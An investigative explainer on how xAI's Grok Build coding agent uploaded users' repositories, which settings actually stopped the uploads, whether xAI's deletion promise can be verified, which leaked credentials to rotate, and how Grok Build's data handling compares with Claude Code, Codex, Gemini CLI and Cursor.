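Testers found only one setting that stopped Grok Build from uploading a repository, the line `disable_codebase_upload = true` in a configuration file on the user's machine. xAI's public settings page did not mention it. The "Improve the model" switch and the /privacy command, which users were more likely to find, mainly covered what xAI did with data after receiving it.

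This makes it hard to judge xAI's statement of July 15 that users had always been able to disable "data upload". The company added, in a passage that Willison quotes, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Whether that is true depends on which setting xAI meant, because a privacy setting in a coding agent can govern three different things:

- **Transmission:** whether code leaves the user's machine.
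- **Retention:** whether the company keeps the code after receiving it.
- **Training:** whether the company uses the code to improve its models.

Blocking transmission also prevents storage and training, because the company never receives the code. But a company that promises never to train on a repository can still store it for years.

| Control | What it governs | Who could use it | Where xAI documented it before July 12 | Did it stop the codebase upload? |
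|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | Training | Anyone with a consumer account | Consumer privacy policy | No |
| /privacy | Retention | Users without ZDR | The tool's user guides, by June 13 | It did not block sending in a test, but xAI had probably switched the uploads off by then |
| ZDR | Retention | Teams | Website, in the guide for companies | No published test |
| API key | How the user logs in | Anyone paying for API access | Website, in the guide for companies | No published test |
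| `disable_codebase_upload` in the configuration file | Transmission of the repository | Anyone who knew about it | Not on the public settings page | Yes |
| `telemetry` and `trace_upload` in the configuration file | Transmission of session traces | Anyone who knew about them | The tool's configuration guide, but not the public settings page | Tests established only that they stopped traces |
| `GROK_TELEMETRY_ENABLED` and `GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD` (environment variables) | Transmission of session traces | Anyone who knew about them | Not on the public settings page | Tests established only that they stopped traces |

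### "Improve the model"

This switch is in the account data settings on grok.com. Although cereblab had turned it off before the run, Grok Build uploaded a whole repository as a git bundle, and the server's settings reply still enabled uploads (`trace_upload_enabled: true` and `upload_enabled: true`).

The evidence for this switch is better than for any other control, because cereblab tested it while the uploads were running and kept the uploaded bundle. One run is enough to show that the switch didn't reliably prevent transmission.

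According to cereblab, xAI's consumer policy describes the "Improve the model" switch as a way to opt out of model improvement, and only for data the company receives afterwards. The switch may have worked exactly as xAI described it. TNW writes that the privacy toggle "was supposed to prevent data transmission" and did nothing, which is unfair to xAI if TNW means this switch. Still, someone who turned it off could easily have thought that their code was now private.

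The "Improve the model" switch may not have governed training on code from Grok Build. Dhravya, a developer who examined the program with Claude Code and commented below cereblab's analysis, listed training under the /privacy command instead. According to Tech Dev Notes, the setting that /privacy has opened since July 28 also covers training. So a subscriber who had turned off only "Improve the model" may have needed to opt out separately for code.

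### What /privacy did

After xAI pointed users to /privacy on July 13, cereblab tested the command by recording Grok Build's traffic. In a July 14 note, cereblab reported that /privacy was a retention setting and did not block what the program sent.

That matches xAI's description of the command. But the test probably came too late to show what /privacy did before the disclosure. xAI had disabled the uploads on the server side by July 13, so the command had no codebase uploads to block unless cereblab forced them back on for the test. The July 14 note doesn't describe the test procedure.

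Dhravya's examination doesn't rule out that /privacy stopped some uploads earlier. The command sends the user's choice to an xAI address ending in `setCodingDataRetention`, and xAI records it as `codingDataRetentionOptOut`. The uploads depended on a different value, `trace_upload_enabled`, which xAI's server sent to the program. The server could have returned `false` for that value to anyone who had opted out, but Dhravya wasn't sure whether it did. A capture from an opted-out account in June or early July would answer the question, but none appears to be public.

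### When /privacy appeared

Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.29* (2026) shows that xAI had documented /privacy in the tool's user guides by June 13, a month before the disclosure. The command itself may be older, since the entry records only that the guides now covered it. TNW and cereblab's July 14 note are therefore wrong to say that xAI "added" the command after the disclosure.

Gergely calls /privacy a hidden command, which is a slight exaggeration. The command list on xAI's website as of June 28, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/modes-and-commands.md* (2026), has 31 entries, including commands for changing the colour theme and generating a video, but not /privacy. xAI might have added it on July 4, when, according to Tech Dev Notes, the company expanded its command tables. It was listed by September, when xAI's *Modes and Commands* described it as "Show or toggle privacy and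 data-retention status".

Accounts also conflict on how long an opt-out lasted. CBINEWS quotes cereblab as calling /privacy a per-session switch and objecting that no developer should have to opt out again every session. If that was right, anyone who forgot to run the command in a new session would have returned to the default setting.

The choice more likely applied to the whole account. Dhravya found that the program sent it to xAI's server, which would be an odd design for a setting that expired when the user closed the terminal. xAI also said that the command deleted previously synced data, which must have included data from earlier sessions. From July 28 the choice appeared in the settings menu, and on team accounts only an administrator could change it. By then it was clearly an account setting, although xAI may have changed how it worked that day. Opting out, restarting the program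 and checking the status would test this, but neither cereblab's write-up nor the comments below it include such a test for the July version.

### Zero data retention

xAI had documented ZDR for Grok Build well before the disclosure. A copy of *Enterprise Deployments*, xAI's guide for companies, has the date June 16, and in it xAI promises zero retention to any team that has the arrangement.

The guide also describes how data moves through a session. A version from June 28, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/enterprise.md* (2026), lists six phases. The program gathers the prompt and file contents, sends them over an encrypted connection, and the model processes them. Tools then run on the user's machine, the response comes back, and the session ends. The list accurately describes the model channel, but it includes no phase in which the program packs up the repository and sends it to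 a storage bucket.

cereblab's search for a mention of the uploads had not covered this guide. It would have been a natural place to disclose them, so their absence makes it more likely that xAI hadn't told customers about them anywhere.

The omission also affects the ZDR promise. xAI wrote in the guide that it kept no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer" for ZDR customers. The inference layer is the part of the system that runs the model, and the repository bundles went elsewhere. In a broader statement on July 13, quoted by Axios, xAI said that "no trace and code data is ever retained" for these customers.

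Nobody appears to have published a capture from a zero data retention (ZDR) account. Grok Build may have skipped the upload for those teams, or xAI may have received their repositories and discarded them. Gergely summarises xAI's response as saying ZDR customers were unaffected, but xAI had promised only not to keep their data.

Companies would also have had difficulty preventing uploads with a firewall. In the guide, xAI lists the servers that Grok Build contacts, explains which ones a company can block, and says that if it blocks `code.grok.com`, "Sessions stay local-only". But cereblab captured session and repository data going to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, which the program also needs to reach the model. xAI described that server's purpose as "Inference proxy, settings".

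A company could therefore have blocked every optional server on the list and still let most uploads through. In cereblab's tests, this would have stopped only the upload of a repository of about 3 GB, whose contents went straight to `storage.googleapis.com`. xAI described that address only as a backup source for downloading the program. To stop the other uploads, the company would have had to inspect the encrypted traffic and block requests to `/v1/storage`, which the guide gave it no reason to do.

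### Logging in with an API key

xAI said on July 13 that Grok Build also respected ZDR when people used it with an API key. The Hacker News summarised this as ZDR covering "enterprise teams and API use", which makes it sound as if a key were enough.

Using an API key probably wasn't enough to get zero data retention (ZDR). xAI's *Security*, last updated on October 10, says that ZDR applies to a whole team and can't be enabled for a single key, so a developer using a key was covered only if their team had ZDR. Otherwise, xAI stores API requests and responses for 30 days. xAI makes API users a stronger promise about training, saying it never trains on their data without explicit permission. These are the October terms, and the ones in force in July may have differed.

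xAI does give API customers a way to check their status. Every response from the API carries a marker called `x-zero-data-retention`, set to true or false. It can reveal that a team never had ZDR in the first place, but it can't prove that xAI stored nothing.

cereblab tested only consumer logins, so there is no capture showing whether Grok Build uploaded repositories when a developer used a key.

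### The settings on the user's machine

Grok Build reads a user's preferences from a file called `config.toml`. On July 13, wetlink, the user whose log had listed 339 queued uploads, tested several settings in that file and posted the results below cereblab's analysis.

The setting that governed repositories was this one:

`[harness]`
`disable_codebase_upload = true`

wetlink tried to defeat it by forcing uploads on through environment variables. The program logged that it had skipped the repository upload, and it queued nothing. Forcing the uploads on was important, because xAI had already switched them off from its server and an ordinary run would have proved very little.

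xAI's server was also sending `disable_codebase_upload: true` that same day, so the local line and the server's setting matched. The test shows that the value `true` blocks the upload. Whether the local line would also have worked in early July, when the server's setting enabled uploads, depends on which setting the program uses when the two conflict.

wetlink at first got this partly wrong. The file has two further settings, `telemetry` and `trace_upload`, which are meant to stop session traces. wetlink initially reported that the program silently ignored both, and warned that they created "false confidence". Later that day, wetlink withdrew the claim. The test machine had environment variables set, and these had overridden the file. Without them, the program's log showed that it was following the file and that trace uploads were off.

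The corrected order of precedence is environment variables, then the configuration file, then the server's settings. A user's own choice therefore overrides xAI's, and the local setting should have blocked repository uploads in early July too. wetlink's evidence comes from the program's own log, which is weaker evidence than a recording of the network traffic.

Because of this order, a company's setup script that sets `GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD` to true overrides a developer's `trace_upload = false` in the file. Setting the variable to false avoids this, but only when the developer starts Grok Build from a terminal with that value set. wetlink recommended using both. The repository setting was more reliable because the environment variables in wetlink's test couldn't override it.

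Administrators had a stronger option in `requirements.toml`, a file whose values take priority over environment variables and the server, according to xAI's guide for companies. xAI suggests using it for "disabling telemetry", among other uses. An administrator who did this may have stopped session traces without knowing about them. In their comments, wetlink doesn't mention testing this file.

Ordinary users would have struggled to find any of these settings. xAI's public settings page as of June 27, preserved in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/settings.md* (2026), covers scrolling speed, keyboard navigation, the shortening of long conversations and file-editing tools, but not uploads. wetlink found `telemetry` and `trace_upload` in the configuration guide that comes with the program, but did not report finding `disable_codebase_upload` there. By October the public list in xAI's *Reference*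 had grown to well over a hundred settings, but still included none of the three.

None of these settings affects the model channel. If the agent opens a password file during a task, the contents go to xAI regardless of the user's trace and repository settings. A separate setting, `respect_gitignore`, makes the agent's search and read tools skip files that Git ignores. It is off by default, and it wouldn't have protected the .env file in cereblab's test because Git was tracking that file.

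### One subscriber, before and after July 13

In a hypothetical case, a SuperGrok subscriber turns off "Improve the model" in early July and changes no other settings. A few days later, the subscriber asks Grok Build version 0.2.93 why a project's login page fails. The project's history contains a database password committed in January and deleted in February.

The model channel carries the question, the login page's code and any other file the agent opens. Through the storage channel, Grok Build also sends a bundle of the whole repository, including the January password, and a session trace with the contents of the opened files. On wetlink's machine, the program queued copies of the project from before and after each turn of the conversation, so a long session could produce many uploads. Turning off "Improve the model" doesn't stop any of this data from being sent, though it may keep xAI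 from training on it.

On July 14 the subscriber asks the same question with the same version and settings. The question and the opened files go to the model as before. If the server has sent this account the same flags as cereblab's, the program sends nothing through the storage channel, and the January password stays on the machine. xAI made this change from its server, without any action by the subscriber.

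xAI says it stopped retaining coding data by default on July 12, but the tests showing that the uploads had stopped date from July 13. For some hours in between, Grok Build may have been uploading repositories that xAI no longer intended to keep.

### Was the choice always respected?

xAI's claim may be literally true. Version 0.2.93 had a setting that disabled repository uploads, any user could add it to the configuration file, and it worked in wetlink's test. Nobody appears to have tested whether it worked in earlier versions, so the evidence doesn't fully support "always". More importantly, users would have had to look up an obscure setting to stop an upload they didn't know about. xAI also probably didn't have this setting in mind, since two days earlier it had directed worried users to /privacy, not the configuration file.

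More likely, xAI used "data upload" loosely to mean retention. Its next sentence was about retention being on by default, and /privacy was the control it had been recommending. If so, xAI was claiming that it didn't keep code from users who opted out through /privacy. No published evidence contradicts that, but outsiders can't confirm it because they can't see what xAI stored.

Even on that reading, the statement was misleading, because a developer who read that xAI had respected a choice to disable "data upload" would naturally conclude that the code had never left the machine. xAI has published nothing to show that /privacy kept code from being uploaded.

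cereblab captured a full repository upload with "Improve the model" switched off, so xAI's claim would be false if it meant that setting. But xAI doesn't appear to have said that the setting controlled uploads.

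## What changed for stored code, and was the old data deleted?

xAI says it stopped keeping Grok Build users' code by default on July 12, 2026, and it promised to delete the code it had already collected. Both changes happen on xAI's servers, where outsiders can't look. As of early December, xAI does not appear to have announced that the deletion is finished, and no outside auditor appears to have checked it. Anyone who used Grok Build before mid-July should therefore replace the passwords and keys it could have sent, whatever xAI has done with its copies.

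### What the new default covers

Before the change, xAI kept coding data from everyone without zero data retention (ZDR) unless they opted out. Under the new default, it keeps data only from people who opt in. This is an improvement for the many users who never look at their settings.

The default applies only to storage. Files the agent opens still go to the model on xAI's servers, which must hold them at least until the model has responded. The July 15 statement, which Willison quotes at length, doesn't specify how long the servers can hold this text before xAI counts it as retained.

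The statement also does not define "coding data". The term presumably includes the repository bundles and session traces, but it may not include ordinary logs of the model channel. xAI says in its Security FAQ that it stores API requests for 30 days, and it lists no exception for Grok Build. A developer who uses the tool with an API key and without ZDR may therefore have a month of prompts and opened files on xAI's servers, even with "retention" off. The FAQ gives no comparable period for subscribers who log in with a personal account.

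It's also unclear whether the new default affects usage statistics, which xAI didn't mention in its statement. cereblab captured requests from version 0.2.93 to Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, and to an event-logging address on grok.com, but doesn't report finding code in them.

### Does July 12 fit the evidence?

xAI's date seems inconsistent with two facts. The tests that found the uploads had stopped are from July 13, and xAI was still telling users that day to turn retention off with /privacy.

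The tests are consistent with the date because xAI could have stopped keeping the files on Sunday, July 12, while installed copies of Grok Build continued sending them until Monday. The user's machine would receive the same success code whether the server kept or discarded the upload.

It's also possible that xAI only changed the server-side flag and later described this as disabling retention. The July 13 tests show that xAI had changed the flag by then, but it may have done so earlier. Time zones could account for the rest of the gap, because 5 p.m. on Sunday in California was already midnight in UTC.

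The company's post is harder to explain, unless its writer didn't know about Sunday's change or the change had not yet reached every account. The /privacy command would still have been useful on Monday because it also deleted data that xAI had already stored, but xAI described it as the way to disable retention as well.

xAI may instead have chosen the new default after Monday's criticism and backdated it by deleting whatever had arrived since July 12. Its statement that it disabled default retention "starting on July 12th" would allow this. The statement would then be accurate about which data was kept, but a user who checked the setting on July 12 would have found retention on.

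The most likely explanation seems to be the single flag change and a badly informed post. It requires only one action from xAI, which outsiders did observe, and cereblab probably published on Sunday. A screenshot of the /privacy status on July 12 or 13, from an account that had never made a choice, would help settle this, but the comments below cereblab's analysis don't include one.

The exact date makes little difference to users' data, because Musk promised on Monday evening (UTC) to delete everything uploaded "before now", which would include anything xAI had stored during any gap between the two dates. The date matters more for judging how accurately xAI described its own actions.

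### The consent screen

On July 28, xAI added a passage to its FAQ about a screen that asks Grok Build users for permission to keep their data, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. In the October 10 version of the FAQ, xAI says the screen is "to allow us to retain data to improve the product and model".

Asking permission is consistent with a default of off. How much protection it gives depends on the design of the screen, though, and the FAQ leaves out the important details:

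- Which answer is selected when the screen appears?
- What happens if the user closes it without choosing?
- Do people who installed Grok Build before the screen existed see it too?

If the screen opens with "allow" highlighted, a developer in a hurry could press Enter and nominally consent to xAI keeping their code. If most users did the same, xAI could keep most users' code while truthfully saying that retention was off by default. Highlighting "don't allow" instead would protect developers who press Enter in a hurry.

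Nobody appears to have published a description of the screen detailed enough to answer these questions. The published source code includes the terminal interface, so it might contain the answers, but only if the program itself sets the preselected answer. Installing Grok Build fresh and using a new account would be a more direct test, and using an older account would show whether existing users get the screen.

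The FAQ also omits xAI's July promise that retention would be off by default, although customers would look for it there. It tells users without ZDR that they "can disable code data retention" through /privacy or the settings menu. Someone who read only this would reasonably conclude that retention was on until they disabled it. But the sentence could be meant for people who agreed on the consent screen and later changed their minds, so it isn't evidence that xAI has reversed the default.

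The choice also covers more than Musk asked of users in July, when he wanted "some amount of data" for debugging. According to Tech Dev Notes, the /privacy setting offers only "Opt in" and "Opt out" for retention and training together. A user who is willing to help xAI fix crashes but doesn't want a model trained on their employer's code apparently has to opt out of both.

### Has the default held?

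No published evidence shows that xAI has gone back to keeping code by default. The evidence that it hasn't is thin too.

The most recent hands-on test is Brethof AI's *Grok Build review*, which covers version 1.0.52 on Linux and says it was fact-checked on October 15. It reports that telemetry was off. This is only mildly reassuring, because telemetry and coding data have separate settings, and the review doesn't describe capturing the tool's traffic. The review also praises Grok Build for working without an account and describes trying it with models from outside xAI, but it doesn't say which setup was used for the telemetry check. A tester without an xAI account might not see what an ordinary subscriber sees. xAI had also moved past the tested version by November 5, when it had reached 1.0.77, according to Releasebot.

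xAI's privacy policy doesn't settle the question either. ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, gives October 11 as the date on the current policy. The version it captured on July 12 allowed xAI to use data "to develop and improve our Service and to conduct research". ConductAtlas had not checked whether that clause survived into the October version.

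ConductAtlas counts similar clauses at 273 of the 343 platforms it compares. These clauses set the limit of what a company may do with data, and the Grok Build default is a narrower promise within that limit. If the clause is still in force, xAI could probably start keeping code by default again without changing its policy, so users who rely on notices of policy changes would not hear about it.

Companies that want a firmer promise can still get ZDR. In July they had to ask xAI's sales department for it, but by October a team's administrator could turn it on in xAI's console, where that option was available. ZDR disables features that depend on stored data, such as file storage and batch processing, and xAI calls its 30-day retention "the better choice" for most teams. That advice covers the API as a whole, and someone who uses only Grok Build may not miss those features.

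The July default also doesn't cover every product called Grok Build. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) reports that on August 20, xAI made a separate product of that name available on every plan, on the web and on phones. Users describe an app or a game in a chat, and Grok builds it. xAI keeps these chats and building sessions so that users can return to an app and publish it, and they can't avoid this by switching to a private chat.

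The web and phone product has a good practical reason to keep sessions, since an app that vanished after each one would be useless. But its privacy controls differ from those in the terminal tool. The "Improve the model" switch governs whether xAI may use the sessions, including data from the finished apps, to improve its models. Someone who remembers only that "Grok Build" stopped retaining data in July could easily assume that the change covers the web and phone product too.

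### Did xAI delete the old data?

xAI's July 15 statement described the old data both as deleted and as still being deleted. The first wording probably described how things would stand once the work was done. Axios ran into the same ambiguity, with a headline that has the company wiping the data and an article that says it will.

On July 14, cereblab described the deletion as "not yet confirmed complete". TNW wrote that no independent audit had confirmed it, and CBINEWS wrote that nobody could verify it independently. These reports are from the first days, when xAI could hardly have finished. But xAI doesn't appear to have since said that the deletion is complete, or to have written to the people whose code it held. The Grok Build section of its October FAQ covers only current settings.

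xAI's own terms give a rough idea of how long deletion ought to take. ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* records that period in the privacy policy. The enterprise terms, according to ConductAtlas, promise that xAI will delete user content within 30 days of the session in which the customer submitted it, with exceptions. Neither rule was written for a mass deletion of repositories. But if xAI had worked to the same schedule, it would have finished by mid-August.

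If the enterprise rule was already in force before July and covered repository bundles, xAI should have deleted an enterprise customer's May uploads by the end of June. xAI has not said whether it deleted them.

xAI probably did delete the main store. Musk made the promise in public and in absolute terms, breaking it would expose the company to legal trouble, and the files cost money to keep. This is a guess from xAI's incentives, however, and the same incentives would not necessarily lead it to track down every copy.

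### What proof would require

The way Grok Build stored files affects how hard they are to delete. In a record that cereblab captured, each file's storage address included the word "dedup" and a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the system was probably designed to store a file once and reuse that copy whenever the same file appeared again.

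This saves space, but it complicates deleting one person's data. If two users had uploaded the same file and their sessions shared a stored copy, xAI would have to check that the second user's session no longer used the copy before deleting it for the first. The captures don't show whether xAI shared copies between accounts. Deleting everyone's data avoids the problem, because xAI can empty the whole bucket. Musk's promise to delete everyone's data may therefore have been easier to carry out than the company's offer, earlier that day, to delete the data of each user who typed /privacy.

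Even if the bucket were empty, copies of the data could remain. Cloud storage can keep older versions of a file and can keep deleted files recoverable for a set time. xAI may also have made backups. The data is gone only when all of these copies have expired or xAI has deleted them.

Employees may also have made their own copies. Musk said stored data was helpful for debugging, and an engineer investigating a crash might have downloaded the session to a laptop or added it to a collection of test cases. Emptying the bucket would not delete those copies. The bucket's access logs, if xAI kept them, would show who had read which files and when, which would help establish whether anyone had looked at users' code.

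Data derived from the code is the hardest to delete. A bug report may quote a few lines of code, and a search index may contain fragments. No published evidence shows that xAI used the code for training, but if it did, deleting the files would not remove their effect on the model. xAI promised to delete "coding data", and it's doubtful whether that phrase covers any of this derived data.

An outside auditor with access to the storage settings, the logs and the list of systems that read from the bucket could check most of Musk's claim that "zero anything whatsoever will remain". Nobody could strictly prove it, because the auditor would still depend on xAI to disclose every system, but a published audit would be much stronger evidence than a post on X.

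xAI says in its FAQ that it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which an outside firm examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit covers general procedures and would not normally confirm that particular files were deleted. xAI shows the details only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

According to ConductAtlas, xAI's privacy policy says users may have the right to request access to their personal information or its deletion, subject to legal exceptions. A user could therefore ask what xAI still holds from Grok Build, though xAI might argue that source code isn't personal information. Users would still have to take xAI's word for the answer, but a false reply to a formal request is riskier for a company than a vague post, at least where the law grants this right. Nobody appears to have published a reply to such a request.

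### What users can find out for themselves

Deleting the data protects users, but it also removes the best record of what xAI took. One person commenting below cereblab's analysis said that passwords and private research had leaked, and asked for help preparing evidence for a court. The commenter gave no proof and also made claims about other companies that are hard to believe. But a user with a better-founded complaint would also have trouble gathering evidence. Before deleting the repositories, xAI could have sent each user a list of the ones it held, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

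Users can partly reconstruct the list from their own machines. The log where wetlink found the queued uploads was at `~/.grok/logs/unified.jsonl` in July, and it includes the names of the folders they came from. An entry doesn't prove that an upload arrived, but it's safest to assume it did when deciding which passwords to replace.

A second folder, `~/.grok/upload_queue`, held the packed files until the program had processed them. An empty queue doesn't rule out an upload, because according to cereblab the queue empties both when an upload succeeds and when the program gives up. cereblab saw copies of about 3 GB accumulate with each turn of the conversation and warned that they could fill the disk. xAI's deletion of data on its own servers doesn't remove copies left on a user's machine.

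### Which passwords and keys to replace

Deleting xAI's copy of a credential doesn't help if someone has already copied it. There's no evidence that anyone did, but the owner can't rule it out. Replacing a key usually takes far less time than dealing with a break-in, and The Hacker News advised users not to wait for xAI.

Take a hypothetical project that a developer worked on with Grok Build in early July. It contains three secrets.

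If a .env file tracked by Git contains a payment service key, that key should be replaced whether or not the agent ever opened the file, because the repository upload included the current contents of tracked files. If the agent did open it, the key also went to the model and into a session trace, as the fake key did in cereblab's test. Even with the uploads turned off, the file's contents will go to the model the next time the agent opens it.

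The developer committed the database password and later removed it, so it remains only in the project's history. It is the easiest to forget, but it should be replaced too. CBINEWS reports that cereblab's upload contained keys deleted months earlier. cereblab's own write-up doesn't mention deleted keys, but any would have been in the history included in the uploaded bundle. Removing the password from the history now would protect future copies of the project, but not one already uploaded. The password doesn't need to be replaced only if the developer has since changed it, or erased it from every stored version before first running Grok Build.

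While fixing a bug, the agent read a Git-ignored file containing the key for an email service. The key probably stayed out of the Git bundle, but it should still be replaced because reading the file sent its contents to the model and, in July, also to a session trace.

If the agent had never opened the ignored file, the answer would depend on how Grok Build packed the project, since an ordinary archive could include ignored files but a Git bundle would not. Developers should replace the key if they find an archive of the folder in the log. They should also replace it if they can't tell whether the agent read the file, since cereblab found that the agent readily opened files that seemed relevant to the task.

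Replacing a key means creating a new one with the service that issued it, switching the software over, and then cancelling the old one. The old key keeps working until the service cancels it, even if the developer removes it from the .env file. Many services record when and from where somebody used a key, and those records are worth checking back to the first day the developer ran Grok Build. The new key should go somewhere the agent won't read it, or the next session may send it to xAI too.

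Users reported that the uploaded files included SSH keys and a password manager's database, which need different treatment. The owner of an SSH key has to remove the old key from every machine that accepts it. Changing a password manager's master password protects only the current copy of its encrypted database, and the uploaded copy still opens with the old one. If the old master password was weak, the owner should change the passwords stored inside, starting with email and bank accounts.

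Source code, customer records and family photos can't be replaced, so deletion is the only remedy xAI can offer for them. Their owners have to trust xAI's statement that it deleted the data.

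## Does Grok Build now protect code better than other coding agents?

On July 15, xAI wrote that Grok Build now "goes beyond other major coding products to protect user privacy", in a passage that Gergely quotes, but it named no rivals. The claim is strongest on storage and training, where xAI promises individual subscribers stricter defaults than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do. It is weaker elsewhere because Grok Build still sends the model the same kind of data as its rivals do, OpenAI's Codex was open source more than a year earlier, and outsiders have tested the traffic of Claude Code and Codex more recently than Grok Build's.

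The table covers the tools as they run on a subscriber's own computer.

| Tool and date of policy | What leaves the machine | What the company keeps by default | Training by default | Public source code | Published traffic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build, July and October 2026 | Prompts and files the agent opens | No coding data, according to xAI; no period given for model traffic | No, xAI asks permission | Yes, since July 2026 | No uploads after the July switch-off; no test of version 1.0 or later |
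| Claude Code, May 2026 | Prompts and files the agent opens | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | The user chooses | No | No repository upload in July or October |
| Codex, November 2026 | Prompts and files the agent opens | No period given | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, since April 2025 | No repository upload in July or October |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | Prompts and files the agent opens | Closed to individual subscribers since June | Depends on how the user signs in | Yes | No repository upload in October; July test incomplete |
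| Cursor, July 2026 | The same, plus the project's code in pieces for an index | Index data, no period given | Not in Privacy Mode, which individuals must choose | No | None |

### What the tools send

All five tools send the provider whatever the agent reads. With repository uploads off, Grok Build is no better or worse than the others in this respect.

Claude Code has a feature similar to xAI's session traces, but the main difference from Grok Build in July is that Claude Code asks first. After a session, it may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, and it sends nothing if the user declines. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, if the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation and the raw session log, including source code and file contents, and Anthropic keeps them for up to six months. Claude Code removes API keys that match known patterns before uploading.

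Rival companies also receive whole repositories when users run their agents in the cloud. Claude Code on the web copies the repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and Codex Cloud works on OpenAI's computers. This happens only when users start a cloud session, whereas Grok Build uploaded repositories from people who were running it locally.

### How good are the traffic tests?

cereblab also captured the traffic of three rivals. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle, according to The Hacker News. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, sent none while idle, but a quota cut off its run on a realistic task. The Gemini result is therefore weak, because Grok Build made its uploads around each turn of a conversation, and an idle test might have missed those too.

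In October, The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reported repeating the test with newer versions of the three tools. The site ran each tool three times, with canaries planted in four places, and found no canary or sign of a git bundle in any request. The only large request outside the model traffic came from Codex and contained about 400 KB of usage metrics but no file contents. AI models run the site, and it lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the article's judge, so it would be better if someone unconnected to any of the companies repeated the test.

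Three clean runs can rule out an upload that happens every time, but not an occasional one. If a tool uploaded the repository in half of its sessions, three clean runs would still happen one time in eight. More runs would solve that problem, but not the bigger problem that all nine runs used one prompt, one machine and default settings. A company can switch a feature on for only some accounts, and a tool may behave differently during a long task.

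Still, two testers working about three months apart got the same result for Claude Code and Codex, so it seems unlikely that either tool routinely uploads repositories as Grok Build did. Grok Build's clean runs are older, from July 13.

Nobody appears to have published a similar capture for Cursor, although a commenter below cereblab's analysis asked for one.

### How Cursor indexes code

Gergely says xAI should have followed the example of Cursor, which now has the same owner as Grok Build. But Gergely appears to be wrong that Cursor builds its index on the developer's machine. According to course notes from the training company KodeKloud, which summarise Cursor's privacy pages, Cursor uploads the code itself in encrypted chunks to compute the embeddings. By default it skips files that Git ignores.

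Willison (2025) quotes Cursor's description of how it then answers a question about the code. If a developer asks why a login page fails, for example, Cursor turns the question into an embedding too, and a database called Turbopuffer finds the stored embeddings most similar to it. The server sends back a disguised file path and a range of lines for each match. The program on the developer's machine then reads those lines from the local disk and sends them to the server, where the model uses them to answer.

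Cursor's server therefore doesn't need a lasting copy of the code. According to Willison, Cursor in Privacy Mode kept raw code no longer than a single request. But Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department as of May 2026, says that only an older "Legacy" mode stores no code, and that in the current Privacy Mode Cursor may store some encrypted code to support advanced features.

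The index is also somewhat sensitive. Willison points to research suggesting that embeddings can reveal almost as much as the original text, and ConductAtlas found no limit in Cursor's policy on how long the company keeps them. Cursor says users can turn indexing off.

With its uploads off, Grok Build probably sends less of a project than Cursor does with indexing on, since Cursor's index covers files that nobody has asked about. This counts in favour of xAI's claim. Before the uploads were switched off in July, Grok Build would have sent more than Cursor.

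### Storage and training

xAI's claim is strongest for a subscriber who never changes a setting. xAI says it keeps none of that person's coding data by default, and the consent screen was still in SpaceXSI's *FAQ* on October 10.

Anthropic keeps an individual's Claude Code data for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows training. Its May policy describes training as the user's choice but doesn't specify which answer is preselected. A July help page applies the 30 days to conversations the user deletes, so undeleted sessions may be kept longer. Anthropic can also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its rules, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, as of November 2025.

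OpenAI may train on what Plus and Pro subscribers do in Codex unless they turn this off in ChatGPT's data controls. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, updated in early November, gives no retention period. In June, a user complained that the documentation explained how to archive a session but not how to delete one (*Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*).

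Google's case is less straightforward because individual subscribers can no longer use Gemini CLI. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* gives June 18 as the cut-off and directs subscribers to Antigravity, a newer product. People can still run Gemini CLI with an API key, and Google's *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* links to different terms for paid and unpaid use. Google does not use paid-tier prompts to improve its products, according to an April 2025 copy of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

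Antigravity's terms are much looser. As of May, unless the user changed a setting, they allowed Google to use people's interactions to improve its products and machine learning, and allowed its employees and contractors to read them. *Urgent* (2026), a February post on Google's forum, complained that there was no such setting, only a switch called "Enable telemetry". Google told another user, j1251, in *Data privacy for commercial use* that this switch does stop the collection. So users can opt out, but few would guess from the switch's name that it covers their source code.

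According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on code from users who turn on Privacy Mode, and it has zero-retention agreements with its model providers. Prompts that trigger abuse detectors are an exception. Business accounts get Privacy Mode automatically, but Defra warns that free and Pro users have to turn it on themselves.

On paper, xAI's default is the strictest of the five for individuals. However, Anthropic's 30-day retention period covers prompts and the model's replies, while xAI's promise may not cover its logs of the model channel. If it doesn't, xAI might be keeping the same material for as long as Anthropic does, or longer. Outsiders can't inspect any of these companies' servers, and only xAI has recently had to delete repositories that its users didn't know it had.

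The advantage disappears for developers who pay through an API key. xAI and Anthropic both keep their requests for 30 days as standard.

xAI's promise to large customers is stronger than Anthropic's, but not clearly stronger than OpenAI's. Since June 9, Anthropic has kept data from its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days, even for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Axios names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the models affected. xAI lists no such exception for Grok Build. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers, and previewed a way to check for misuse without its staff seeing the content.

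### Public source code

xAI has published Grok Build's code, as OpenAI had already done with Codex and Anthropic has not done with its own agent. *Grok Build Goes Open Source* (Vaughan, 2026) dates Codex's release to April 2025 and calls Grok Build the second major coding agent to publish its harness. That count leaves out Gemini CLI, which is also open source. Antigravity has no public repository, according to Amplifying's *Google Antigravity*.

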